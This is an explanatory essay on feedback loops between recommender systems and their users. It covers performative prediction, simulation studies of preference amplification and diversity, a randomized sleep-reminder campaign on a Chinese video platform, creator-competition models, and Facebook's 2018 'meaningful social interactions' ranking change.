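The condition for convergence holds here. Her taste moves by half an hour for each hour of prediction, so ε is 0.5, and for squared error γ and β are equal. The remaining distance to 2 halves each month. If her taste were 1 + 1.5 × prediction, the condition would fail and the predictions would run 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and upwards. (A real taste would level off at some point, if only because a week has 168 hours.)

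By the firm's measure, the model improves every month until it is perfect. But Marta now wants twice as many workouts as she would without the app, so the app created half of the demand the model predicts.

The firm could get the same result with two other users. One is a man who tires of repetition, and whose taste is 3 − 0.5 × prediction. The predictions for him go from 0 to 3, then 1.5, then 2.25, and also approach 2. The other is a woman who wants two hours a week whatever the app does. In all three cases the final prediction and the final taste are both 2, so the error is zero. The app has raised Marta's taste by an hour, lowered the man's by an hour and left the woman's unchanged. Because the error is the same in all three cases, the firm cannot use accuracy to detect the app's influence.

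The earlier months don't show that the app changed Marta's taste, even though her taste rose with the predictions. Suppose she took up exercise in January and each month her taste moved half of the remaining way towards two hours, whatever the app showed her. Her taste would again be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and the logs would be identical. Real data usually reflect both causes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extend the framework to data that shift partly because of the deployed model and partly for outside reasons, and work out when repeated retraining can keep up. Retraining uses only the latest data, so it can keep up with the total change without separating the two causes. To separate them, the firm would have to vary the app's predictions for reasons unrelated to Marta, for instance at random, and see whether her taste changed with them.

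*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that the problem extends well beyond this simple equation. It proves that a learner can always find accurate predictions efficiently, even if outcomes change abruptly in response to them. Accurate here means calibrated. If a model gives some videos a 70% chance of being watched, users should watch 70% of them, and the same should hold within many subgroups of users. The outcomes then look as if they were drawn at random from the model's probabilities, so an observer might well conclude, in Perdomo's words, "It's just a great predictor."

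His proof assumes that predictions change outcomes but not the facts about people that the model uses as inputs. This assumption fits a forecast of heart disease from a patient's age and smoking history, but it fits a feed less well because what a user watches today becomes part of the model's input tomorrow. The result therefore describes one step of the loop between a recommender and its users better than it describes the whole loop.

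High accuracy on an app's own users can also mislead. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider predictions that affect an app's existing users, all its potential users, or both. In the worst case, existing users change to fit the predictions while the wider population changes in the opposite direction. For example, a fitness app's users might grow keener on exercise while everyone else loses interest in it. The app's predictions would then be accurate for its existing users but a poor guide to whom else it could attract. Rodemann and colleagues also find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

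### Influence that outlasts the model

In Marta's equation, her taste depends on the app's current prediction but not on its earlier ones. If the app went back to predicting zero, her taste would immediately return to one hour. The basic framework also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whichever models came before it.

People's follow lists on X did not revert when they switched the algorithm off, which is evidence against this assumption. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers a "stateful" version of the framework, in which the data can depend on every model deployed so far, and gives recommender systems, such as those on music platforms, as an example. In that version, a firm that discovers an unwanted influence may not be able to undo it by restoring last year's model, because its users have changed in the meantime.

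### Why the stable model may not be the best one

In Marta's case the stable point is also optimal, since no model can have an error below zero. In general, neither property implies the other. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with an abstract model that has one setting, θ. Each data point is a number z, and the loss on it is z × (θ² + 1). Deploying the model changes the average z to √(a₁θ + a₀), where a₁ and a₀ are constants. For example, let a₁ be 2 and a₀ be 3, and let θ range from −1 to 1.

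On any fixed set of data with a positive average, the best setting is θ = 0 because it minimizes θ² + 1. Retraining therefore settles at 0, the stable point, where the average of z is √3 and the loss is about 1.732. At θ = −0.2, the multiplier θ² + 1 rises to 1.04, but the average of z drops to about 1.612. The loss is then about 1.677, the lowest possible, so −0.2 is the optimal point.

A firm that started at the optimal point would leave it at the next retraining. On the data collected there, switching to θ = 0 appears to cut the loss from 1.677 to 1.612. Once the firm makes the switch, the data change and the loss rises to 1.732.

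Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower performative risk: learning, which fits the data as they are now, and steering, which moves the data to where a lower loss is possible. In this example, going from 0 to −0.2 raises the loss on the current data by 0.069, but the resulting change in the data lowers the loss by 0.124, so the net improvement of 0.055 comes entirely from steering.

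A recommender that steers its users can look as though it understands them. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, warns that a recommender might achieve high engagement by making people's preferences more predictable rather than by predicting them well. Perdomo proves that a model can even be perfectly calibrated and still have a performative risk at least as high as that of any alternative. Suppose an app places videos so that a user watches each one with exactly the probability the app predicted. If it predicts 50% for every video, she watches half of them and the predictions are perfectly calibrated. But they are useless for telling which videos she will watch, and their squared error of 0.25 is the highest possible in this case. If the app instead predicts 100% for some videos and 0% for the rest, she watches the first group and skips the others. The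 error falls to zero, even though the app has learned nothing about her and could have chosen the two groups at random.

A firm can check whether a model is stable by fitting a new model to its latest data and seeing whether the new one does better. It can't check whether the model is optimal this way, because it has no data from models it never deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

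"Optimal" also refers only to the loss that the firm chose. If that loss measures lack of engagement, the optimal recommender may be the one that changes its users the most. A firm that merely retrains has no method for finding that recommender, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the search is usually much harder than finding a stable point. (They add that under certain assumptions a stable point is a good approximation to the optimal one.)

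### What a firm can do once it knows its influence

A blind recommender still influences people. The firm in the example tried only to predict Marta, but her taste still doubled. Some researchers nonetheless propose blindness as a deliberate safeguard, since training then does not reward the system for changing its users. This protection is limited because, as Krueger and colleagues stress, removing the incentive to change people's preferences does not create an incentive to preserve them. Carroll and colleagues found in simulations that even a myopic recommender pushed users' preferences towards one spot, though less strongly than one trained for long-term engagement.

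Suppose instead that the firm worked out Marta's equation. It would know that she wants one hour of workouts without the app, and that each hour the app predicts adds half an hour. It could keep her taste at 1.2 hours by having the app act on a prediction of 0.4. The app would then show her fewer workouts than she wanted, and its prediction would be 0.8 hours too low. This restraint would look like a fault on a dashboard that reported only accuracy and engagement.

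The firm could also use the equation to sell more advertising. If the app acted on a prediction of 6, Marta would want four hours a week. The prediction would be wrong by two hours, but a firm that earned its money from viewing time would have little reason to correct it. To protect users, Carroll and colleagues propose training a model on past interactions to anticipate how a new recommender would change preferences, and then penalising unwanted changes. A firm that wanted those changes could use the same model, so an estimate of influence protects users only if the recommender's objective also gives some weight to what happens to them.

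How much a firm could gain by exploiting its influence depends on how strong that influence is. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a platform's ability to steer people through its predictions "performative power". If each predicted hour added only 0.05 hours to Marta's taste, acting on a prediction of 6 hours would raise it from 1 hour to 1.3. The experiments on real feeds don't show how large this effect is for a taste like hers.

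## How a changed user changes the recommender

When a firm retrains its recommender on recent behaviour, any change in its users carries over into the next version of the model. Retraining changes each user's embedding, the list of numbers that represents her tastes, and the parts of the model that all users share. The new version then selects the next items she sees, and her responses to them become training data for the version after that.

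A user can respond only to items that scored high enough to appear, so the loop corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates. Suppose the app overestimates Marta's interest in golf and underestimates her interest in pottery. It shows her golf videos, she skips them, and the next version shows her fewer. But it never shows her pottery, so it collects no data that could correct the low estimate, and the error can last for years. The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally showing people items with low or uncertain scores to collect data on those items.

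Outsiders can rarely watch a platform retrain its model, so most research on the feedback loop between users and recommenders uses simulations, in which artificial users respond to recommendation algorithms.

### Early simulations

In 2018, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt studied what they called algorithmic confounding, which arises when a firm trains a recommender on behaviour that its earlier recommendations helped cause. They concluded that this confounding makes people's choices more alike and the recommendations less useful to them. In 2019, Ray Jiang and colleagues analysed "degenerate" feedback loops. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) summarise this early work as showing that a recommender that reinforces its own past recommendations narrows what people see, and that small initial biases can grow into large imbalances.

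Facebook's model of the loop, described in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), adds users whose tastes change. In each round, the recommender scores each item by how likely the user is to be interested in it, then picks items at random, with higher-scoring items more likely to be picked. The user reacts, and her tastes drift slightly towards the items that suit her and away from the others. The recommender records her reactions before the next round.

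The researchers found that her preferences never reach a fixed point, where further rounds would leave them unchanged, even when the drift is mild. In the performative-prediction example, the process settled when feedback was weak, but here every round pushes the user further in the direction she already leans. In simulations, her probability of liking an item rose towards 1 if she was inclined to like it at the start, and fell towards 0 if she wasn't. This "preference amplification" was stronger when the recommendations were less random. It also occurred with harmful material that made up only a small part of the pool, provided the user had some initial liking for it.

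However, the drift is an assumption of the model, so the model can't confirm that it happens. The model describes what the loop would do to people whose tastes change in this way, and experiments on real feeds have not established how many people that is.

Bhagat and colleagues also report an experiment on a real video recommender. To protect users who regularly saw many videos with borderline nudity, the platform ranked such videos lower for them. These users then saw fewer of them, and their overall engagement rose by 2%. Perhaps the loop had been giving them more of this material than they wanted, or the replacement videos may have been better.

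### Individual and collective diversity

Later simulations start from records of real purchases. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers, sorted into 1,561 categories such as vitamins. They trained several algorithms on the first six months of data, then simulated two years of shopping, retraining the algorithms every month. For each purchase, a simulated customer took one of the recommender's 20 suggestions with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the customer chose independently from popular items, previous purchases and a few unfamiliar items.

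The Gini coefficient measures how concentrated purchases are. It is 0 when they are spread evenly over items and close to 1 when nearly all go to one item. The more often customers took the recommender's suggestions, the more evenly each customer's purchases were spread. Between no adoption and full adoption, the average individual Gini coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm. But for most algorithms, the combined purchases of all customers became more concentrated.

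The two findings are compatible because each person's purchases can become more even while the shop's total sales become less even. Suppose Ana buys 9 boxes of tea and 1 box of vitamins, Ben buys 9 tins of paint and 1 box of vitamins, and Carla buys 9 balls of yarn and 1 box of vitamins. After a year of recommendations, each of them buys 5 of their usual product and 5 boxes of vitamins. Each person's Gini coefficient has dropped from 0.4 to 0. But vitamins have gone from 3 of the shop's 30 sales to 15, and the shop's coefficient has risen from 0.15 to 0.25.

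The effect varied by algorithm. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items. Everything else stopped selling, and the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled. NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate algorithm in the test, reduced that overlap by up to a third and left collective concentration about the same as it would have been without recommendations. The least active tenth of customers barely changed under either algorithm.

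A customer's purchases can become "broader" without including anything new, because the individual coefficient covers only items she has bought at some point and measures how evenly she divides her purchases among them. With NeuMF, sales of niche items rose mainly because previous buyers bought them again.

In 2026, Barlacchi and colleagues repeated the exercise with eight algorithms, on Amazon data and on listening records from the music service Last.fm. On the Amazon data, collective demand again became more concentrated as adoption increased. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 at full adoption. The change was mild on Last.fm, where listeners had far more artists to choose from and fewer in common.

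This time, the researchers also followed individuals over the two years. At the end, people who took more recommendations again spread their consumption more evenly than people who took fewer. But everyone's consumption became less even over time, whatever the adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the apparent gain in individual diversity illusory.

The simulation included an adoption rate of zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation, so the simulated users' own habits must account for at least some of the narrowing. Those habits favour popular items and past purchases by design. Isolating the recommender's effect requires comparing users who follow it with users who don't at the same date, and that comparison mostly shows greater individual diversity among those who follow it. Someone's listening can therefore be narrower than it was two years ago but still broader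 than it would have been without recommendations.

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, May 2026) reports a simulation with even simpler users. In each of 50 rounds, every user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and gave it a good rating, and the researchers retrained the algorithms on the result. Almost every algorithm still concentrated its recommendations on fewer items over time. The original data reflected real tastes, but the simulated users neither developed new tastes nor preferred one recommended item to another. The loop can therefore concentrate demand without changing what anyone wants.

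The simulations differ on which algorithms are best. MultiVAE, another neural model, was among those that made Amazon customers most alike in the 2025 simulation, but Holzleitner and colleagues found that it recommended more of the catalogue than most algorithms did. The most accurate algorithm in the 2025 simulation also preserved diversity best, while the most accurate ones in Holzleitner and colleagues' simulation covered relatively few items. The two simulations used different data, measures and rules for how people choose, so a platform could not safely pick an algorithm based on either one.

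Holzleitner and colleagues also tested re-ranking, which moves less popular items up the list before the user sees it. On a large set of film ratings, only strong settings reduced the bias towards popular items in all 50 rounds. On sparser data, re-ranking often did little. They kept the re-ranking on throughout, but a measure that ends after a week can also have lasting effects if the recommender learns from people's responses to it, as may have happened on a Chinese video platform in 2022.

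### A sleep reminder that increased night use

In their June 2026 preprint, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang analyse a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. The platform wanted to be seen to discourage late-night viewing, so it recruited 28 celebrities, mostly actors and singers, to record videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers, as a friend might, that it was late and time to sleep.

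From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the recommender added a small bonus to the scores of these videos for a random 10% of users between 1 and 5 a.m. A reminder still had to outscore other videos to appear. Once one appeared in a user's feed, the bonus ended for that user, so each user received at most one boosted reminder. An average user receives about 400 videos a day, or 3,200 over the eight days of the campaign.

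Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this treatment group with 100,000 from the control group, all active on the first day. At least one reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.48% of the treatment group and 2.26% of the control group, where the videos received no bonus.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. In the campaign week, night use (time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m.) was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. The difference shrank after the bonus ended but did not disappear:

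| Week | Difference in night use | Difference in total use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (campaign) | +13.82% | +2.07% |
| 1 | +6.93% | +0.86% |
| 2 | +6.14% | +0.80% |
| 4 | +4.95% | +0.94% |
| 6 | +4.80% | +0.85% |
| 8 | +3.60% | indistinguishable from zero |

The figures for the campaign week differ slightly from those above because the table uses one observation per person per week instead of one per day. The weekly analysis better shows how certain the results are, since eight days of one person's viewing are not eight independent observations. The effect on night use is far too large to be chance in either analysis. The lasting effect on total use is less certain, since it passes only a lenient statistical test in weeks 1, 2 and 6 and is indistinguishable from zero by week 7.

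### Intent-to-treat and complier estimates

The percentages so far are intent-to-treat estimates, which compare everyone assigned to the treatment group with everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they received a reminder. Random assignment makes these two groups comparable. Comparing people who received a reminder with people who didn't would be misleading, because only people on the app in the small hours can get a boosted reminder, and they use it more at night anyway.

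But an intent-to-treat estimate averages over many people whom the campaign never reached. The campaign changed whether a reminder appeared for only about 16 people in 100 (18.48% minus 2.26%), whom statisticians call compliers. If the campaign affected people only by putting a reminder in their feeds, the compliers account for the whole difference between the groups, and the average effect on them is the intent-to-treat effect divided by 0.1622, or about six times as large. By this method, Luo and colleagues estimate that a reminder raised total use among compliers by 13.51% and night use by 92.85%.

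The second figure expresses the increase as a percentage of the average night use of people without a reminder, so it does not mean that compliers nearly doubled their own night use. About a third of the sample never opened the app at night during the campaign, but compliers did, so their usual night use was presumably well above that average. If it was three times as high, the same increase would be about 31% of their usual night use.

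Two checks suggest that the campaign had its effect through the night-time feed. Among people who never used the app at night during the campaign, the treatment and control groups did not differ. The campaign also didn't change how long people watched live streams, which the bonus did not cover.

The reminders may also have had their intended effect on some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, though a difference of that size could well be due to chance.

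### The proposed mechanism

Luo and colleagues propose that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content, just as Marta's app showed her no pottery. The campaign showed these users a celebrity, they responded well, and the recommender adjusted their feeds in response. The researchers call this forced exploration, because the bonus pushed videos into feeds where the normal ranking would not have put them.

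Their model of the process describes a group of users with a true preference θ for the category, on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommender has an estimate m of that preference, which also sets the category's share of the feed. New data move the estimate part of the way towards the truth:

new estimate = m + ω(θ − m)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the data are more informative. Changing a recommendation policy takes work, so the platform in the model changes it only if the estimate has moved by more than a threshold Δ. The researchers call the range of smaller movements the inaction zone.

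The invented values θ = 0.5, m = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1 illustrate the effect of the campaign. In an ordinary week, users see little celebrity content, so the data are poor and ω is only 0.05. The estimate would move by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which is inside the inaction zone, so the platform changes nothing. During the campaign, users see more celebrity content and ω rises to 0.5. The estimate then moves by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the platform raises the category's share to 0.3. Match quality, defined as 1 minus the squared gap between θ and the share, rises from 0.84 to 0.96. People watch more when the match is better, so their use stays higher after the campaign ends.

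This model assumes that θ never changes and that the reminders reveal a preference people already had, so they induce no preference shift. Several rival explanations of the results depend on dropping this assumption.

### Evidence from the feed

Luo and colleagues infer a policy update from the mix of videos in people's feeds, which they sorted into 38 categories. They did not observe the update directly. They had no access to the recommender's embeddings, and the platform did not tell them the size of the bonus. The table gives the change in some categories' share of recommended videos in the treatment group, relative to the control group.

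| Category | Share in control group | Change in campaign week | Change in weeks 1–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Film and television | 9.63% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.26% | −1.00% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.83% | −1.29% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

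These changes are small. A relative increase of 3.89% raises games' share of recommended videos from 3.92% to about 4.07%. But these are averages over the whole treatment group, and if only compliers' feeds changed, the effect on them was about six times as large.

The researchers then measured how often each category had appeared, before the experiment, in the feeds of people with a strong interest in celebrities. The categories most closely linked to celebrity entertainment by this measure gained the most, and the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance. This fits a recommender that had revised its estimate of what people like and applied the revision to related material.

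Some details fit less well with the idea that the recommender had discovered an unmet demand for celebrities. If it had, celebrity videos would probably have gained the most, but they gained less than games or anime and lost more than half of that gain after the campaign. Music lost ground even though many of the 28 celebrities were singers.

The mix could also have changed without any update to the recommender's estimate of users' tastes. The recommender takes the time of day into account, and it may always show more games at 3 a.m. than at noon. If so, treated users' daily mix would contain more games because they spent more time on the app at night. Comparing feeds at the same hour of the night would help to separate the two explanations.

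The model also predicts larger effects on users the recommender had more to learn about. Luo and colleagues expected these to be people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. They divided users into five groups by how much of it they had seen. The share of celebrity videos rose most in the second and third groups, by 1.13% and 1.71%, and fell by 0.05% in the group that had seen the most. But none of the differences between groups is statistically significant, so this pattern adds little support for the model.

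### Persuasion, novelty and advertising

If people watched more because the reminders were unusual, the increase should have been mostly in views of the reminders themselves and should have ended with the campaign. The increase lasted for weeks and extended to other videos, which counts strongly against a novelty effect.

Persuasion is harder to rule out, because the celebrities may have made late-night viewing more appealing, whatever their script said. Luo and colleagues argue that such an effect would fade as people forgot the message, and would not change the mix of categories so systematically. But the effect on night use fell by half in the week after the campaign, and then declined more slowly.

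The researchers take most seriously the possibility that the reminders acted as advertisements for celebrity content. Other studies have found that advertising can increase demand for related products and that its effects can outlast the campaign. To test this, they split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate

The conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that a person plays. Luo and colleagues treat the number of videos recommended as the recommender's contribution and the conversion rate as the users' contribution. If the reminders had worked as advertisements, conversion should have risen most in the categories linked to celebrities. It rose in nearly all categories, and any extra rise in the linked ones was no larger than chance could explain. They conclude that the recommender had become better at choosing individual videos within each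 category, and that advertising alone is unlikely to explain the results.

They acknowledge that the reminders might instead have made people fonder of the platform in general, which would also raise conversion everywhere. They respond that live-stream viewing didn't change and that one short video is very little advertising. The first point is a good one, but the second also counts against their own explanation, since one short video is very little training data too.

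The retraining loop weakens the advertising test. If a reminder had given someone a new taste for celebrities and games, she would have watched more of both, and the recommender would then have recommended more of both. A change in recommendations therefore doesn't prove that the user stayed the same. As with Marta's workouts, the logs can look identical whether the user already had the taste or the recommender helped create it.

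Habit may also have played a part, since someone who stays up watching videos for a week may keep doing it. Luo and colleagues reject this explanation because a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix across 38 categories. But a habit of being online at 3 a.m. could change the mix if the recommender shows different things at that hour.

Habit would also fit the timing, since the lasting effect was mainly at night. If night use makes up 15% of total use, a 14% increase at night would raise the total by 2.1% with no change during the day, which is about the whole increase in the campaign week. A feed that matched people's tastes better should also hold them longer in the afternoon, unless the recommender had learned mostly about their night-time tastes. But habit can't explain why night use first rose, so at most it prolonged an effect that had another cause.

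Random assignment leaves little doubt that the campaign raised night use. The recommender's learning is a plausible reason the effect lasted and spread to other categories, and novelty does not explain it. But the evidence does not show how much of the lasting effect came from the recommender and how much from changes in the users.

### Spillovers to the control group

Treatment and control users shared one recommender and one pool of videos, so the campaign may also have affected the control group. This interference can happen in two ways. The platform trains the shared parts of its model on everyone's responses, including those of treated users. And if treated users watch certain videos more, those videos may rise in the ranking for everyone.

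Luo and colleagues expect only limited interference because just 10% of users were in the treatment group and the campaign changed a tiny part of what they saw. The platform also updates its models in batches, which delays any effect on other users, and a person's embedding depends mainly on her own viewing history. They add that interference would push the control group in the same direction as the treatment group, making the measured difference smaller than the true effect, so they treat their estimates as lower bounds.

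This holds only if the changes to the shared model also made control users watch more. If the model shifted towards games because treated users watched more of them, it may have given some control users worse recommendations, so that they watched less. The measured difference would then overstate the effect. With a treatment group of 10%, the error is probably small in either direction.

The shared model also limits what the experiment can reveal about the mechanism. If the platform had retrained the shared parts of its model because of the campaign, both groups' feeds would have changed, and a comparison between them would largely miss it. The measured difference has to come from what the recommender stores about each person. For a complier, this would mean that her response to one reminder slightly changed her next recommendations, her responses to those changed the following ones, and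 the changes accumulated over several weeks. That is a narrower claim than a change in the platform's overall policy, which is how the model with its inaction zone is most naturally read. (The researchers themselves describe the cost of updating as a simplification.)

The platform could test the claim by repeating the campaign and excluding the responses of a random half of the treated users from the data that update their embeddings. If night use stayed higher only among users whose responses were included, the recommender's learning would be responsible. If it stayed higher in both halves, the reminder would have changed the users themselves.

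## How creators, users and other platforms adapt

The simulations of the retraining loop kept the catalogue fixed, so the simulated customers chose from the same Amazon products and the same musicians no matter how the recommender changed. On a real platform, creators change what they make when the ranking or the audience changes. Users change how they click once they have a theory of how the software works, and both groups take material to other platforms.

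### The creator game

Theorists study creators' choices as a game, a situation in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own choice. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) presents such a game for recommenders, in which two or more creators each make one item.

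The game describes each user by a list of numbers for her tastes, and each item by a list of numbers for what it contains. To get an item's value to a user, multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. If Marta's tastes are 0.9 for soup and 0.1 for workouts, a video with 2 units of soup and 1 of workouts is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 to her. The platform knows all these numbers and shows each user the item worth most to her. Each creator then receives

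payoff = number of users won − (quality)^β

The item's list of numbers can be drawn as an arrow whose length is the item's quality and whose direction is its genre. The video above has a quality of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, and its genre is two parts soup to one part workout. The exponent β is at least 1 and sets how steeply costs rise with quality. When β is 2, doubling the quality quadruples the cost. A creator can win users by raising quality, which helps with everyone, or by moving her genre towards one group, which may lose her another.

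In equilibrium, creators in this game choose at random from a range of items, which Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret as variation among creators. No creator settles on one fixed item, because if two tied for an audience, either could take all of it with a slightly better video. With one user, two creators and β = 1, each creator picks a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A video of quality 0.7 then wins with probability 0.7 and costs 0.7 to make, so its expected profit is zero, as it is for every other quality in that range.

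Whether creators specialise in different genres depends on how much it costs to please everyone at once. Suppose one user cares only about soup and another only about workouts. A video worth 1 to one of them and nothing to the other costs 1, so making one for each user costs 2. A single video worth 1 to both has a quality of √2 and costs (√2)^β, or 2^(β/2). That is 1.41 when β is 1, which is cheaper than two videos, and 2.83 when β is 3, which is more expensive. The two options cost the same when β is 2.

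Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold of this kind, which they call β\*. Up to the threshold, an equilibrium exists in which everyone works in one genre. Above it, every symmetric equilibrium (one in which all creators follow the same random strategy) has several genres. For two equally large groups of users, and with quality measured as above,

β\* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two groups' tastes. The threshold is 2 when the groups have nothing in common (90 degrees) and 4 at 60 degrees, and it grows without limit as their tastes converge.

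A more abstract condition covers any number of users. Each item of quality 1 has a list of its values to each user, each raised to the power β, and the list's product is those numbers multiplied together. Creators must specialise if some average of these lists has a larger product than any single item's list. In the soup and workout case with β = 3, the single item with the largest product is an even blend worth 0.707 to each user. Its list is (0.354, 0.354), with a product of 0.125. The lists for a pure soup video, (1, 0), and a pure workout video, (0, 1), average to (0.5, 0.5), with a product of 0.25, so creators specialise.

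The number of creators doesn't affect the threshold, so more competition alone would not produce more genres. When all creators work in one genre, competition drives their expected profit to zero, but specialised creators can make a profit because they face fewer rivals.

Users' tastes are fixed in this game, but one can change them by hand to see what an induced preference shift would do. When β is 3 and two groups' tastes are 90 degrees apart, creators specialise. If recommendations brought those tastes to 60 degrees apart, the threshold would rise to 4, above β, and all the creators could settle in one genre. Some recommenders in the Amazon simulations made customers' purchases more alike. Creators might then make that convergence harder to reverse, because users would have fewer distinct items from which to develop different tastes.

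Creators' effort depends on the ranking rule as well as the audience. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' game, a better video always has a better chance of winning, so creators have a reason to make an effort. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers a recommender that gives each viewer her favourite category regardless of quality. Creators then have no reason to make an effort, and quality collapses. To counter this, a platform may choose to send some viewers videos that aren't worth their time, because those views encourage creators to make better videos, which other viewers enjoy.

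### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Jagadeesan and colleagues cite reports that musicians changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment rules. The best-known case of creators responding to a ranking change began in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would prioritize what friends and family shared and show less from publishers and brands. According to Fortune (2018), he told his product teams to stop focusing on relevant content and to help people have "more meaningful social interactions". Facebook staff shortened the phrase to MSI.

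*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on internal company documents, describes the points system Facebook used to measure interaction. A like earned one point, a reaction such as an angry face or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with some substance earned 30. Multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, a holiday photograph with 1,000 likes and 10 long comments would earn 1,300 points, while a provocative post with 100 likes and 60 long comments would earn 1,900.

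Zuckerberg justified the change with research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for people's well-being. According to the documents, the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

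That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

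Political parties described similar pressure to Facebook's researchers, who wrote it up in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm change had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices.

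This is unusually direct evidence of creators adapting, because the people who changed their posts explained why. But the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has turned nasty has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm. Peretti also had an interest in getting the change reversed, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of 2018. Still, publishers and parties in several countries gave much the same account, and some of them admitted unflattering things about themselves.

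Counts of actual posts are less helpful. Hagey and Horwitz cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political Facebook pages rose by 43% over 15 months. But that period began in autumn 2017, before the ranking change and just after clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angry under any algorithm. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States, in which Republican groups gained although Democratic ones posted more often. The researchers said they could not identify the cause without access to the algorithm. Their result is also about how far posts spread, which can change even if nobody writes differently.

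Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing since long before Facebook existed. The documents made the much narrower claim that publishers and parties had changed what they posted. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, rejected the newspaper's whole series on Facebook's behalf. He denied that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than good, but he did not discuss the 2018 change.

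In one example of that trade-off from the documents, Facebook's data scientists wanted to remove a boost for posts that its software predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. The company removed the boost for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests suggested that this reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing removing it more broadly, but according to an internal memo he would not launch the change if it meant a "material tradeoff with MSI impact".

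### One ranking change and many months of responses

Creators respond to a ranking change at different times, which makes its effect hard to measure. Suppose a platform has 100 creators, 10 of whom post outrage. The firm changes its ranking once so that it rewards outrage, and each month a tenth of the creators who don't yet post outrage switch to it. Nine switch in the first month, about eight in the second, and about seven in the third.

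Suppose that all creators post equally often, that the old rule gave every post the same space in the feed, and that the new rule gives outrage posts twice as much space as other posts.

| Months since the change | Creators posting outrage | Outrage in the feed, new rule | Outrage in the feed, old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 1 | 19 | 32% | 19% |
| 2 | 27 | 43% | 27% |
| 3 | 34 | 51% | 34% |

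If the firm first tests the new rule on a few users, outrage rises from 10% to 18% of their feeds. Creators have no reason to switch to outrage yet, because nearly all of their audience is still on the old rule. Three months after the full launch, outrage makes up 51% of feeds. If the firm had kept a control group on the old rule, it would now see 34% in that group and might conclude that the new rule adds 17 points. The true increase since the launch is 41 points, and the comparison misses most of it because the control group sees content from the same creators. Restoring the old rule would lower outrage only to 34%, where it would stay until creators switched back.

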